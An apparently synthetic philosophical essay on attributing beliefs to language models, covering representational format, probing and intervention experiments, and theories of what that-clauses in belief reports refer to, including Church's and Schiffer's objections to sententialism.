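# Attributing beliefs to AI systems and the question of representational format

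## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI system believes something?

To attribute a belief is to say that a person or thing believes that something is so. People often attribute beliefs to one another, and they now do the same with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After asking a chatbot a question, a user might say, "The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris." Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what AI systems do in terms people can understand, look inside these models for states that would make such a report true. What they have to find depends on what the report means, and philosophers have argued about belief reports since the nineteenth century.

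Much of the interest in this question is practical. If a system has beliefs and goals, knowing them should help us predict what it will do. Detecting deception also seems to require beliefs, since lying means asserting something one does not believe. As *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out, MASK, a test of lying, rests on the premise that language models have beliefs against which an evaluator can judge their statements. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds intention and agency to the notions that depend on belief. The question also matters for moral status. On some theories, a being fares well or badly according to whether it gets what it wants, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many accounts of belief and desire allow agents built on language models to have both.

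### The parts of a belief report

In the sentence "The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", "the model" names the believer and "believes" names an attitude. The that-clause gives the content of the belief, which is how the believer represents the world as being. Belief, desire, supposition, hope and fear are all propositional attitudes, the states that people report with that-clauses. A belief has to fit the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world fits it.

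The attitude matters as much as the content. Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system that believes an earthquake has happened is in a very different state from one that has an earthquake as its goal. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is also not enough, because *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

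A proposition is what someone says with a declarative sentence. It is true or false, and people can express it in different languages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who might have said "La terra si muove" and would believe the same thing as an English speaker who says "the earth moves". On the classical view, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, to believe something is to stand in a relation to a proposition. Philosophers dispute whether the that-clause in a sentence like "Galileo believes that the earth moves" refers to this proposition (propositionalism) or to the sentence inside the clause, as people understand it in the context (sententialism).

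They also differ over grain, or how finely to distinguish contents. Suppose a proposition is just the set of possible circumstances in which it is true. Then "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris has the Eiffel Tower in it" express the same proposition, because they are true in exactly the same circumstances. By the same reasoning, so do "2 + 2 = 4" and "7 + 5 = 12", which is harder to accept. A finer-grained view, on which propositions are made up of concepts arranged in a certain way, can treat all four as different propositions.

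### One fact in three formats

The content of a state is distinct from what carries it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the carrier a "vehicle". It may be a pattern of ink, a pattern of firing neurons or, in a language model, a pattern of numbers. Only some of the carrier's physical features matter. In a paper map, for example, the vehicles are the printed shapes and colours, and the type of paper is irrelevant (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani 2023, *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*).

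Representational format is the way a representation is built and used to carry content. For example, someone could record the Eiffel Tower's location with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is about four kilometres west of Notre-Dame," a dot on a map of Paris, or a latitude and longitude (48.858, 2.294), which fix a point in a space of numbers.

A sentence, a map or a pair of coordinates can get a tourist to the tower, but they differ in what else one can do with them. Adding a dot for the Louvre to the map fixes its distance and direction from every other landmark, which would take a separate sentence for each pair to describe in words. A computer can work out the distance between two places from their coordinates alone. Sentences can use "not", "or" and "if", which are hard to express on a map. For example, it isn't clear where to put the dot for a tower that is either in Paris or in Lyon.

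Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani define a format by the transformations its vehicles allow, meaning the values each vehicle can take and how a change in one limits the values of the others. They compare vehicles to the limbs of an action figure. On some models one leg moves freely, and on others it drags the second leg along. They intend the definition to apply to brain areas and layers of artificial neural networks, and it allows for formats unlike anything people put on paper. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* suggests that neural networks have such a format, in which a web of soft constraints plays the role that explicit symbols and rules play in other systems.

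Changing the format may slightly change the content. The sentence about Notre-Dame puts the tower "about" four kilometres away, while a dot has to go at a particular point. The three formats in the example therefore carry only roughly the same information, and how closely they match again depends on how finely we distinguish contents.

### Inside a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, a system that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote for the task. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how it works. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", it turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises each vector, partly by mixing in information from the vectors of other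 tokens, so that the vector for "Tower" comes to reflect the "Eiffel" before it. At the end, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and gives "Paris" a high one.

The numbers a model computes as it processes a text are its activations, and they vary from text to text. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over an enormous number of examples, until the model predicts well. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

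This division roughly matches an older one between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. That belief is dispositional because it is inactive most of the time but ready for use. When he actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, the attitude is occurrent. He suggests that a neural network's weights encode its dispositional attitudes and its activations encode its occurrent ones. If so, a model could still have the dispositional belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris when nobody is running it.

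The match is imperfect, though. Suppose a user mentions early in a long conversation that her sister lives in Lyon. The model may keep this information available in stored activations for many pages without using it. During the conversation, this looks much like a dispositional belief, but it isn't stored in the weights.

### Probes and interventions

Activations are just numbers, and a researcher needs some way to find out what information they carry. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or formula trained to read one piece of information from them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for geography. They ran 39,585 place names through models of the Llama-2 family and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. Write *A* for the table of activations, one row per place, and *Y* for the true latitudes and longitudes.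 The probe is the grid of coefficients *W* that minimises

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the predicted coordinates *AW* fall from the true ones. The second penalises large coefficients to discourage the probe from memorising its examples, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark then tested the probe on places it had not seen. For the largest model, it accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates (R² = 0.911). Each place is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a linear formula recovers its position on the globe from that point.

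The probe's success does not settle whether the model represents where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the test on static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. Probes on these vectors still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, with no network processing the place names. The language model does considerably better, so it adds something, but a good part of what a probe picks up may be there simply because writers use similar words about neighbouring towns.

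To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers intervene by deliberately changing those activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammar. A researcher trains a probe to read from the activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then erases this information and leaves the rest alone. If the model used to get its verbs right but now produces "the keys is", it had been relying on the erased information. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, apply probing and intervention to belief and report that pushing activations along the directions their probes identify reliably changes the model's behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider such mappings from inner states to beliefs and desires too fragile for researchers to rely on as heavily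 as they do.

Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations at one place after another to see where this brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer, whose effect was expected, a middle layer mattered most. Retraining that layer made the model answer "Rome", and the altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. Restoring activations intervenes on something occurrent, but retraining changes the weights, so if it altered a belief at all, it altered a dispositional one.

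The alteration affected only some of the model's responses. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not go on to name the Eiffel Tower. If we define beliefs broadly, the model has a single belief about the tower's location, which it displays in some settings and not in others. There may be two beliefs if we define them more narrowly, and the researchers changed one of them.

### Format, content and understanding

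"Does the model believe it?" can now mean several things, and it pays to keep them apart.

The question may be about format: whether a believer's states must be structured in a particular way, for instance like sentences. A that-clause contains a sentence, so people may easily suppose that the believer must have one inside as well. Jerry Fodor did think that believers have sentences in their heads, in an inner language of thought, but he argued for this view rather than reading it off the grammar. Dispositionalists, by contrast, hold that a belief is only a set of dispositions to act and, on some versions, also to think and feel. On their view, saying that a system believes something implies nothing about any particular internal state.

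The question may instead be about content, and whether the state must have one definite content rather than several similar ones. Chalmers asks whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, and calls the matter tricky. The state that leads a model to answer "Paris" might have the content that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or only that the word "Paris" tends to come next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) allows that there may be limits to how specifically anyone can determine the "actual content" of a belief. Knowing the state's format would not settle its content, just as an archaeologist can be sure that an undeciphered tablet bears sentences without knowing what they mean.

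Or the question may be about the people who make and hear the belief report. A journalist can correctly report that a model believes a certain protein is a kinase without knowing what a kinase is. Whether she understands her own report is a fact about her, so probing the model cannot reveal it. This still matters to interpretability, because researchers state their findings in their own words and need to know what they are claiming.

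One can answer these questions in different combinations. Chalmers, for example, denies that attitudes require a language of thought. He counts even a mouse's map-like representation of places as an attitude in a generalised sense, because it can be true or false.

### False beliefs and false reports

A belief can be true or false, and so can the report that a model has it. If the change to the altered model went deep enough to count as a change of belief, "The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is a true report of a false belief. "The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is then a false report, even though the tower is there. If a system has no beliefs, every such report about it is false, however many correct answers it gives. Useful predictions don't rule this out, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results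 and still deny that the models believe anything.

Chalmers offers a rule of thumb for telling a false belief from a faulty report. Consistently giving the same wrong answer suggests that a system has a false belief. If the answer changes with the wording of the prompt, the system may have no stable belief on the matter, in which case the error is in the report.

Millière and Buckner describe a more exacting test. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. The researcher checks whether the probe decodes "plural" from the activations, shifts them towards "singular", and checks the verb again. If the verb is now singular, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. The test presupposes that the model's internal state can be correct or incorrect. They argue that this requires a theory of what the state has the function of representing, and such theories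 usually appeal to the learning process that selected the state.

Probes make it easy to confuse a model's errors with the probe's own, because researchers often train and score probes against the facts. Suppose Gurnee and Tegmark's probe puts a small town 300 kilometres from its true position. The model may represent the town in the wrong place, and the probe may have read that correctly. Or the model may represent the town in the right place, and the probe may have misread it. Both cases lower the R² score by the same amount. Detecting lies requires telling these cases apart, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes, and that belief may be false.

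## What does a that-clause refer to?

In the report "Galileo believed that the earth moves", "Galileo" refers to a man and "believed" picks out a relation, which raises the question of what "that the earth moves" refers to. The main answers are a proposition, the sentence "the earth moves", and nothing at all. Each answer comes with an account of the report's truth conditions, which are how the world has to be for the report to be true. If those conditions included something sentence-like in Galileo's head, every belief report would be partly a claim about the format of the believer's mental representations.

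### Propositions

According to propositionalists, the report is true if and only if Galileo stood in the belief relation to the proposition that the earth moves. In symbols, the report has the form *B(g, p)*, where *g* is Galileo, *p* is the proposition and *B* is the belief relation. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer calls this the face-value theory, because propositionalists take the report's grammar at face value.

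The first reason to think that a that-clause refers to a proposition is that speakers of different languages can share a belief. If Galileo and Sara, who speaks only English, both believe that the earth moves, they believe the same thing, and a proposition is a good candidate for what that thing is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar inference from speech to belief. If Sara believes everything Galileo says, and he says that the earth moves, then she believes that the earth moves. This inference is easy to explain if people can say and believe the same things.

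Propositionalists disagree about what propositions are, and two pairs of sentences illustrate their differences. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. A Babylonian astronomer who didn't know this might accept "Hesperus shines in the evening" and reject "Phosphorus shines in the evening". The other pair is "The earth moves" and "The earth moves and 7 + 5 = 12". Since 7 + 5 must equal 12, these are true in exactly the same circumstances, but someone who had never learned to add might believe only that the earth moves.

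Gottlob Frege held that propositions consist of senses. The sense of a name is a mode of presentation, or way of thinking, of the thing it names. In a that-clause, he argued, words refer to their usual senses instead of their usual objects. After "believes that", "Hesperus" refers to one way of thinking of Venus and "Phosphorus" refers to another. The report "Galileo believed that the earth moves" is true if Galileo stood in the belief relation to the combination of the sense of "the earth" and the sense of "moves". This view is fine-grained enough to distinguish the two members of each pair.

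The Fregean view that a that-clause refers to a thought made up of senses may be too fine-grained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the example of Bob Smith saying, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." Bob thinks of himself as "I", but Alice does not, so the sense he attaches to the word can't be part of what she believes. It may also be true that many people believe Bob will solve the problem, although each thinks of him differently. A Fregean can answer that the believer's way of thinking only has to be suitably related to the reporter's, but it is hard to specify that relation without counting every way of thinking of the same man as close enough.

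On the Russellian view, named after Bertrand Russell, the proposition contains the earth itself and the property of moving. The report about Galileo is true if he stood in the belief relation to this structure, written ⟨the earth, moving⟩. The arithmetical sentence adds further constituents, so it expresses a different proposition. The two sentences about Venus express a single proposition, because each name contributes only the planet.

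It seems to follow that the astronomer believes that Phosphorus shines in the evening, even though he would deny it. Naive Russellians accept this. They compare the report to "John is sober today", said of a man who never drinks, which is true but misleadingly suggests that John is sometimes drunk. The report similarly suggests that the astronomer would accept the sentence "Phosphorus shines in the evening". They also borrow John Perry's distinction between what someone believes and how he believes it. On their view, the astronomer believes a proposition and its negation, but in two different ways, so he isn't irrational. Other Russellians agree that there is only one proposition but count the report as false, because they think its truth depends partly on how the astronomer believes that proposition.

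Robert Stalnaker holds that a proposition is a set of possible worlds. The report about Galileo is true if he stood in the belief relation to the set of worlds in which the earth moves. This is the coarsest of these views, and it separates neither pair. If "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name Venus in every world, the two sentences that use them are true in the same worlds. Adding "and 7 + 5 = 12" to "The earth moves" also rules out no worlds. Stalnaker replies that people who seem ignorant of a mathematical truth are really ignorant of what some sentence expresses. That is plausible for a child who hasn't mastered the numerals, but less so for a mathematician who understands every symbol in a conjecture and doesn't know whether it is true.

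Later accounts try to explain how a proposition can represent anything. A list containing the earth and the property of moving is neither true nor false, even if we call it a proposition. For Jeffrey King, propositions are facts about language. Roughly, the proposition that the earth moves is the fact that, in some language, the earth and the property of moving are the meanings of words that stand in a certain syntactic relation, which speakers use to attribute a property to an object. Sentences with different syntax can then express different propositions even if their words have the same meanings. But names still contribute only the objects they name, so King's account distinguishes the arithmetical pair but not the pair about Venus.

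Scott Soames takes propositions to be types of mental act. To entertain the proposition that the earth moves is to predicate moving of the earth, and to believe it is, roughly, to be disposed to perform and endorse that act. In his later work, Soames allows that predicating a property of Venus while thinking of it in a particular way is a distinct act type, so two propositions can represent the same thing and still differ. Peter Hanks also takes propositions to be act types, but thinks predication already involves commitment, since otherwise the thinker could not get anything right or wrong. He distinguishes acts of reference finely enough to separate "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus". Both philosophers can separate the arithmetical pair, because thinking about the sum involves additional acts.

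### Sentences

*In Defence of Sententialism* (Felappi 2014) takes from Schiffer the distinction between propositions, which are contents, and sentences, which have contents and depend on a language. Sententialists hold that a belief report needs only the sentence.

In the simplest version, the report "Galileo said that the earth moves" is true if and only if Galileo stood in a certain relation to the English sentence "The earth moves". Galileo spoke no English, but as Davidson (1968) points out in *On Saying That*, the relation may hold between a person and a sentence he never spoke, in a language he never knew. The difficulty is that the same words can mean different things in different languages. Davidson's example is "Empedokles liebt", which means "Empedocles loves" in German but sounds like "Empedocles leaped" in English. The sentence therefore needs an interpretation, and W. V. Quine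 suggested taking it as the person making the report would use it at the time.

Davidson thought this nearly right. His complaint was that putting the sentence in quotation marks only mentions it. Someone who merely mentions "The earth moves" has said nothing about the earth, so she hasn't said what Galileo said. Davidson's solution was to split the report in two:

Galileo said that. The earth moves.

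Here "that" points to the utterance that follows it. The report is true if and only if some utterance of Galileo's matches the reporter's in content, which makes the two of them "samesayers". For belief, one can replace Galileo's utterance with a belief state.

The split explains why substitution can fail in reports of speech. The earth is the third planet from the sun, but "Galileo said that the earth moves" doesn't entail that Galileo said that the third planet from the sun moves, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) observes. On Davidson's account, changing the words makes "that" refer to a different utterance, which may not match anything Galileo said. The words themselves keep their ordinary reference, so "the earth" always refers to the earth and never to a sense.

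But Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, argues that an accurate report has to adjust the tense of the original remark to fit the report, and that two separate sentences cannot do this. In "Galileo said that the earth moved", for example, "moved" can take its tense from "said", whereas "The earth moved" on its own just puts the movement in the past.

James Higginbotham kept the clause inside the report and held that it refers to itself. As Felappi notes, he took believing a sentence to be having a belief with the same content as that sentence. Kirk Ludwig's version spells out the truth conditions in more detail. One can write them like this:

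$$T(R,u,t) \leftrightarrow \exists s\,[\,B(s,g,t) \wedge I(\text{“the earth moves”},u,t,s)\,]$$

*R* is the report "Galileo believed that the earth moves", *u* is the person who makes it and *t* is when she makes it. *T(R, u, t)* means that *R* is true as *u* uses it at *t*. The double arrow means "if and only if", ∃*s* means "there is a state *s* such that", and ∧ means "and". *B(s, g, t)* means that *s* is a belief state that Galileo, *g*, was in at some time before *t*, which accounts for the past tense of "believed". *I*("the earth moves", *u*, *t*, *s*) means that the quoted sentence, as *u* uses it at *t*, indicates the content of *s*.

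The speaker and the time are needed because what a sentence means can depend on who uses it and when. Felappi's *Otto said that I am a fool. Sententialism, Indexicals and Kaplanian Monsters* treats its title sentence as relating Otto to the sentence "I am a fool". If Felappi makes the report, "I am a fool" has to mean that Felappi is a fool, and it means this only when taken as she uses it.

The explanation of the formula uses the word "content", but the formula has no symbol for a proposition. A sententialist can treat indicating as a match between a sentence and a state, just as two sisters can have the same build without the build being a third thing. Davidson likewise left the synonymy of two utterances unanalysed. He had a further motive, since he thought two people could report the same remark using sentences with different meanings and both be right. That would be odd if each report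 had to name the one proposition the speaker expressed.

How finely sententialism divides contents depends on how strict a match the reporter needs. "The earth moves" and "La terra si muove" are different sentences, but both can indicate the same belief of Galileo's, so a difference in sentence doesn't guarantee a difference in content. "Phosphorus" may do as well as "Hesperus" if it only matters which planet the astronomer was watching, but not if the question is why he got up before dawn to look for a second star. The arithmetical pair also involves different sentences, and a strict standard can separate what they indicate.

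Sententialists can also explain how Galileo and Sara share a belief, because a single English sentence can indicate the content of a state in each of them. They have more difficulty with "Galileo believed something that no one could put into words". A propositionalist can say that he believed an unexpressed proposition. A sententialist must either appeal to a sentence in some possible language or deny that the report relates Galileo to a sentence.

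### The translation test

The best-known objection to sententialism comes from Alonzo Church, who built on a suggestion by C. H. Langford. Felappi sets it out in steps, applied here to Galileo. Suppose the report "Galileo believed that the earth moves" is analyzed as meaning that Galileo believed "The earth moves". An Italian translator would render the report as "Galileo credeva che la terra si muove" and the analysis as "Galileo credeva 'The earth moves'", leaving the English words alone because they are in quotation marks. An Italian who knows no English learns what Galileo believed from the translated report but not from the translated analysis. Church argued that if the two Italian sentences differ in meaning, then so do the English sentences they translate, and the analysis is wrong.

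The argument assumes that a correct translation leaves the reference of the quoted words unchanged. Tyler Burge replied that good translation does not always preserve reference. For example, a good Italian translation of "This sentence has five words" is "Questa frase ha cinque parole", which also has five words. Each sentence refers to itself, so the two refer to different sentences. To keep the original reference, a translator would have to write an Italian sentence about the English one and lose the self-reference. Burge held that belief reports are self-referential too. If so, a good Italian translation of a belief report should refer to its own Italian clause, and the change of reference is to be expected.

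Felappi thinks the reply works without self-reference. She imagines two competent English speakers who hear "Pierre said: 'La neve è bianca'", but only one of them knows Italian. The sentence makes the same references for both, but only the listener who knows Italian finds out what Pierre said about snow. Quotation marks display the words inside them, and people who know those words can't help understanding them. So two sentences can make the same references and still convey different things to a particular audience. Church's Italian learns nothing about the earth from the quoted English, but this doesn't show that the ordinary English report refers to something other than a sentence.

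This seems to answer the translation argument, though not a related objection of Schiffer's about what someone has to grasp to understand a report. Burge's reply also shows that sententialists need a view of translation, because Church's argument succeeds if they require translators to preserve every reference.

### Reports that refer to nothing through the clause

If a that-clause and "the proposition that..." refer to the same thing, one should be able to swap them, but swapping them can change the meaning of a sentence or make it ungrammatical. Cardinal Bellarmine, who warned Galileo against teaching that the earth moves, might have feared that the earth moves without fearing the proposition that the earth moves, or any other proposition. With "hopes" the result isn't even grammatical: "Pia hopes the proposition that Galileo is right." Replacing "proposition" with "sentence" doesn't help,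 so sententialists have the same problem.

Arthur Prior, after whom the puzzle is named, concluded that the clause does not refer to anything. He divided the report differently, into "Galileo", "believed that" and "the earth moves", where "believed that" takes a name on its left and a sentence on its right. The phrase "it is not the case that" also takes a sentence, and nobody supposes that it expresses a relation between something and a proposition. The report is true if and only if Galileo believed that the earth moves, and Prior saw no need to restate this as a relation between Galileo and a further object.

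Prior still has to explain why it follows that Galileo believed something. He reads this as "for some *p*, Galileo believed that *p*", where *p* takes the place of a sentence, not a name. Critics doubt that "for some *p*" makes sense without reintroducing propositions as the things *p* stands for.

Quine considered treating "believed-that-the-earth-moves" as a single predicate, with no more internal structure than "slept". Davidson objected that a language would then contain infinitely many unrelated predicates, one for every possible belief, so no one could learn it. Prior avoids this form of the objection because he keeps the sentence as a separate part of the report.

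Linguists have since proposed another account in which that-clauses do not refer. Elliott (2020) argues that they are predicates of things with content, such as propositions, facts and rumours. In "the rumour that the earth moves", the clause describes the rumour. It can describe what Galileo believed in the same way, without naming it.

### From the clause to the believer's head

None of these accounts of the clause implies that Galileo had a sentence in his head. On one common analysis, "The parcel weighs three kilograms" relates the parcel to the number three. Three is a prime number, but nothing in the parcel is prime. Robert Matthews compares belief reports to such measurements, in which people use one sort of thing to keep track of the state of another. Even if a that-clause refers to something with sentence-like structure, it doesn't follow that the believer contains anything with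 that structure.

As a counterexample, suppose that Galileo kept track of the planets with a mental orrery, a working model in which the earth went round the sun, and relied on it in his reasoning as people rely on their beliefs. The model has no subject or predicate, but it represents the earth as moving, so he could stand in the belief relation to the proposition that the earth moves. The reporter's sentence "the earth moves" could also indicate part of the model's content, which is all that Ludwig's formula requires. There may be other reasons to deny that such a model could be a belief, but the reference of the that-clause isn't one of them.

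The accounts differ in how much they require of the believer. Frege said that people grasp propositions, but he gave no detailed theory of how they do it. Stalnaker's sets of worlds have no subject and predicate that a state could copy. The syntax in King's account belongs to a sentence in some language, and the believer's own states need not share it. Soames and Hanks require the most, because on their accounts the believer must be able to pick out the earth and predicate moving of it. But someone might exercise this ability by adding an arrow to a mental picture of the earth. For sententialists, the sentence belongs to the reporter. On Prior's view, the that-clause has no referent, so it has no referent whose structure could be attributed to the believer.

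The one real exception is the view, held by a few philosophers, that the objects of belief are mental sentences. If "that the earth moves" referred to a sentence in Galileo's head, the report would entail that he had a sentence there. This view differs from propositionalism and from the sententialism of Higginbotham and Ludwig, who take the that-clause to refer to the sentence in the report.

Philosophers use "the object of belief" both for what someone believes and for the thing inside him that carries it, so the two are easy to confuse. Fodor's theory of an inner language of thought connects them. It holds that an organism has an attitude towards a proposition *P* if and only if it stands in the right computational relation to a mental representation that means that *P*. This alone allows the representation to be a map. Fodor then reasoned that because the representation's content is propositional,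 the representation must have the syntactic structure of a sentence. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, others who share his general picture of belief don't make this further inference from the structure of the content to the structure of the representation. Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Ruth Millikan are among those who deny that the representations are sentences or leave the question open.

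The same is true of reports about a language model's beliefs. Someone who thinks a model can't believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because its states are vectors and not sentences needs a premise about what beliefs are, which the grammar of the report doesn't provide.

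## Can one understand a belief report without grasping what is believed?

The people who make and hear a belief report seem to need to understand the sentence embedded in it, even though the report's grammar does not require the believer to have a sentence in his head. Stephen Schiffer based an objection to sententialism on this point. His objection and Church's translation argument are the two main reasons philosophers have given for rejecting the view.

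The objection depends on the difference between grasping a content and referring to it. Someone who has never opened Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* can refer to a proposition as "the proposition that the first sentence of the *Dialogue* expresses". But she doesn't grasp that proposition, because she doesn't know what the sentence is.

### Schiffer's objection

Schiffer starts from the apparent fact that nobody can know that Galileo believed that the earth moves without knowing what Galileo believed. On his view, as Felappi reports it, knowing what Galileo believed includes at least knowing that he had a belief that is true if and only if the earth moves, and that this belief was about the earth and about moving.

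Sententialists seem unable to explain this. If the report relates Galileo to the English sentence "the earth moves", then anyone who knows that he stood in that relation should know what the report states. But someone who knows no English could learn, perhaps from a reliable friend, that Galileo's state matched this sentence in content, and still not know what he believed.

In *Remnants of Meaning* (1987), Schiffer used the objection against Davidson, who splits "Galileo said that the earth moves" into "Galileo said that" and a separate utterance of "The earth moves". Schiffer did not think then that propositions were the remedy, because he denied that believing is a relation to anything. By *The Things We Mean* (2003) he had accepted propositions, and he doubted that any sententialist could answer the objection.

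Seymour (1994), in *Indirect Discourse and Quotation*, objects to Davidson's account, on which the word "that" in a report refers to the utterance that follows it. A speaker could understand "Galileo said that", produce the sounds "the earth moves" and know that she is referring to those sounds, without knowing what they mean. She would then fully understand her own report, as Davidson analyses it, but not know what Galileo said. In practice, people who report a remark usually understand the words they use. Seymour objects that Davidson has to treat this understanding as incidental to the report, when it seems to be part of being able to use such reports at all.

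Lepore and Loewer (1989), in *You Can Say That Again*, defended Davidson by accepting the consequence. They imagine a man who walks into a physics lecture by mistake and hears the physicist say that the team conducted three tests of Bell's inequalities. When a friend asks what the physicist said, the man repeats the remark and admits he has no idea what Bell's inequalities are. Everything he tells his friend seems to be true.

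Felappi thinks this misses Schiffer's point, which is about what it takes to know that a report is true. She reads Lepore and Loewer as arguing that a report can be true even if the reporter doesn't understand it. Nobody should deny that, because what a reporter knows doesn't affect what someone else said or believes. This reading seems a little unfair to Lepore and Loewer, who use the lecture to support their claim that one person may know that another said something without understanding what was said. The man in the lecture does seem to know what he reports, since he heard the remark himself.

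Seymour has a better answer. The man misses part of the content, but he understands that some physicists tested something three times. Davidson's difficulty is that someone could understand the analysis fully and grasp none of the content. The lecture example therefore doesn't settle the matter. That would take a case in which somebody knows about the match with an English sentence but understands nothing of the sentence.

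### Zoltán and the English sentence

Zoltán, who speaks only Hungarian, is one such case. Felappi discusses him, as does Kirk Ludwig (2014) in *Propositions and Higher-Order Attitude Attributions*. Suppose a friend tells Zoltán, in Hungarian, that Galileo had a belief with the same content as the English sentence "the earth moves", which the friend writes down for him.

1. "Galileo believed that the earth moves" is true if and only if Galileo had a belief that matched the English sentence "the earth moves" in content.
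2. Zoltán knows that Galileo had a belief that matched the English sentence "the earth moves" in content.
3. So Zoltán knows that Galileo believed that the earth moves.
4. Anyone who knows that Galileo believed that the earth moves knows what Galileo believed.
5. Zoltán does not know what Galileo believed.

Lines 3, 4 and 5 can't all be true. Lines 2 and 5 only describe the case, and line 4 is Schiffer's principle, so line 1, which is sententialism, appears to be false.

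But line 3 doesn't follow from lines 1 and 2. Line 1 specifies only when the report is true. Two sentences can be true in exactly the same circumstances even though a person knows what only one of them states, as with "The earth moves" and "The earth moves and 7 + 5 = 12". A sententialist could accept lines 1 and 2 and deny line 3.

To repair the argument, Schiffer's side needs a stronger version of line 1. Sententialists usually want to explain what belief reports mean, and not just to list the circumstances in which they are true. So line 1 becomes:

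1*. "Galileo believed that the earth moves" has the same content as "Galileo had a belief that matched the English sentence 'the earth moves' in content".

Line 3 follows, given the sententialist's own account of "knows". On that account, Zoltán knows that Galileo believed that the earth moves if and only if he has a piece of knowledge that matches "Galileo believed that the earth moves" in content. According to line 2, he has a piece of knowledge that matches the longer sentence. If the two sentences have the same content, that knowledge also matches the shorter one.

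This version is valid, but a sententialist can still reject 1*, as James Higginbotham did. He held that the ordinary report and the explicit report about a quoted sentence differ in content, so Zoltán can know what one states without knowing what the other states. Felappi considers this a departure from sententialism. She argues that if both reports refer to the same sentence and state that Galileo believed it, then knowing what one states can't require more than knowing what the other states.

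Higginbotham may not have to accept this. Ludwig's truth conditions for belief reports mention speakers, times and belief states, and hardly anyone who talks about Galileo has those in mind. One can correctly describe when a report is true without giving a synonym for it. But Higginbotham still has to explain what the ordinary report has that the explicit one lacks, and Felappi points out that Higginbotham's answer relies on a matching relation he never defines.

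What Zoltán is missing shows up when he tries to draw inferences. Lepore and Loewer extend Davidson's account to belief by treating the report about Galileo as

$$\exists s\,[\,B(s,g) \wedge SS(s,\text{that})\,]$$

followed by an utterance of "The earth moves". Here *B(s, g)* means that *s* is a belief state of Galileo's, *SS* is the relation of having the same content, and "that" points to the utterance. Suppose we add the premise that the earth moves and conclude that Galileo believed something true. This looks valid, but nothing in the formula connects the truth of the utterance with the movement of the earth. In the parallel case of speech, Lepore and Loewer supply the missing premise:

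That utterance is true if and only if the earth moves.

English speakers already know this, so they don't notice that they rely on it. Zoltán doesn't know it, so although he may have learned at school that the earth moves, he can't use that fact to work out whether Galileo was right.

### The same problem for propositions

Ludwig replies to Schiffer that propositionalists have the same problem. Suppose the friend tells Zoltán, again in Hungarian, that Galileo stood in the belief relation to the proposition that the English sentence "the earth moves" expresses. According to propositionalists, "that the earth moves" refers to this proposition, and the report is true if and only if Galileo stood in the belief relation to it. Zoltán now knows that Galileo stood in that relation to that proposition, but he still doesn't know what Galileo believed. Although a proposition doesn't belong to any language,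 this doesn't help someone who can identify it only through an English sentence.

A propositionalist might object that Zoltán has only a description, "whatever this sentence expresses", while the that-clause refers to the proposition itself. Felappi makes a similar point against Ludwig, arguing that two terms can refer to the same thing and still contribute differently to what a person knows. For example, someone can know that the tallest man in Florence owns a villa without being able to name anyone who owns one.

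The description also picks out the proposition only contingently. If English had developed differently, "the earth moves" might have meant that the sun is hot, and the description would then have picked out a different proposition. Davidson's critics raised the same worry about his account, and Seymour discusses Peter Smith's remedy, which is to consider the utterance as having the content it actually has. Zoltán's friend can use the same remedy and say that Galileo believed the proposition that the sentence *actually* expresses. This picks out the same proposition however English might have developed, and Zoltán still doesn't know what Galileo believed.

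The friend could also name the proposition "Alpha" instead of describing it. If the name and the that-clause each contribute only the proposition, as a Russellian would expect, "Galileo believed Alpha" and "Galileo believed that the earth moves" have the same content, and Zoltán knows what both state. The same follows if propositions are sets of possible worlds, as Stalnaker holds, because Zoltán can use the name of a set without knowing which worlds belong to it.

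Referring to the right proposition is therefore not enough. To keep Schiffer's principle, a propositionalist has to hold that the that-clause also presents the proposition in such a way that anyone who thinks of it in that way grasps it.

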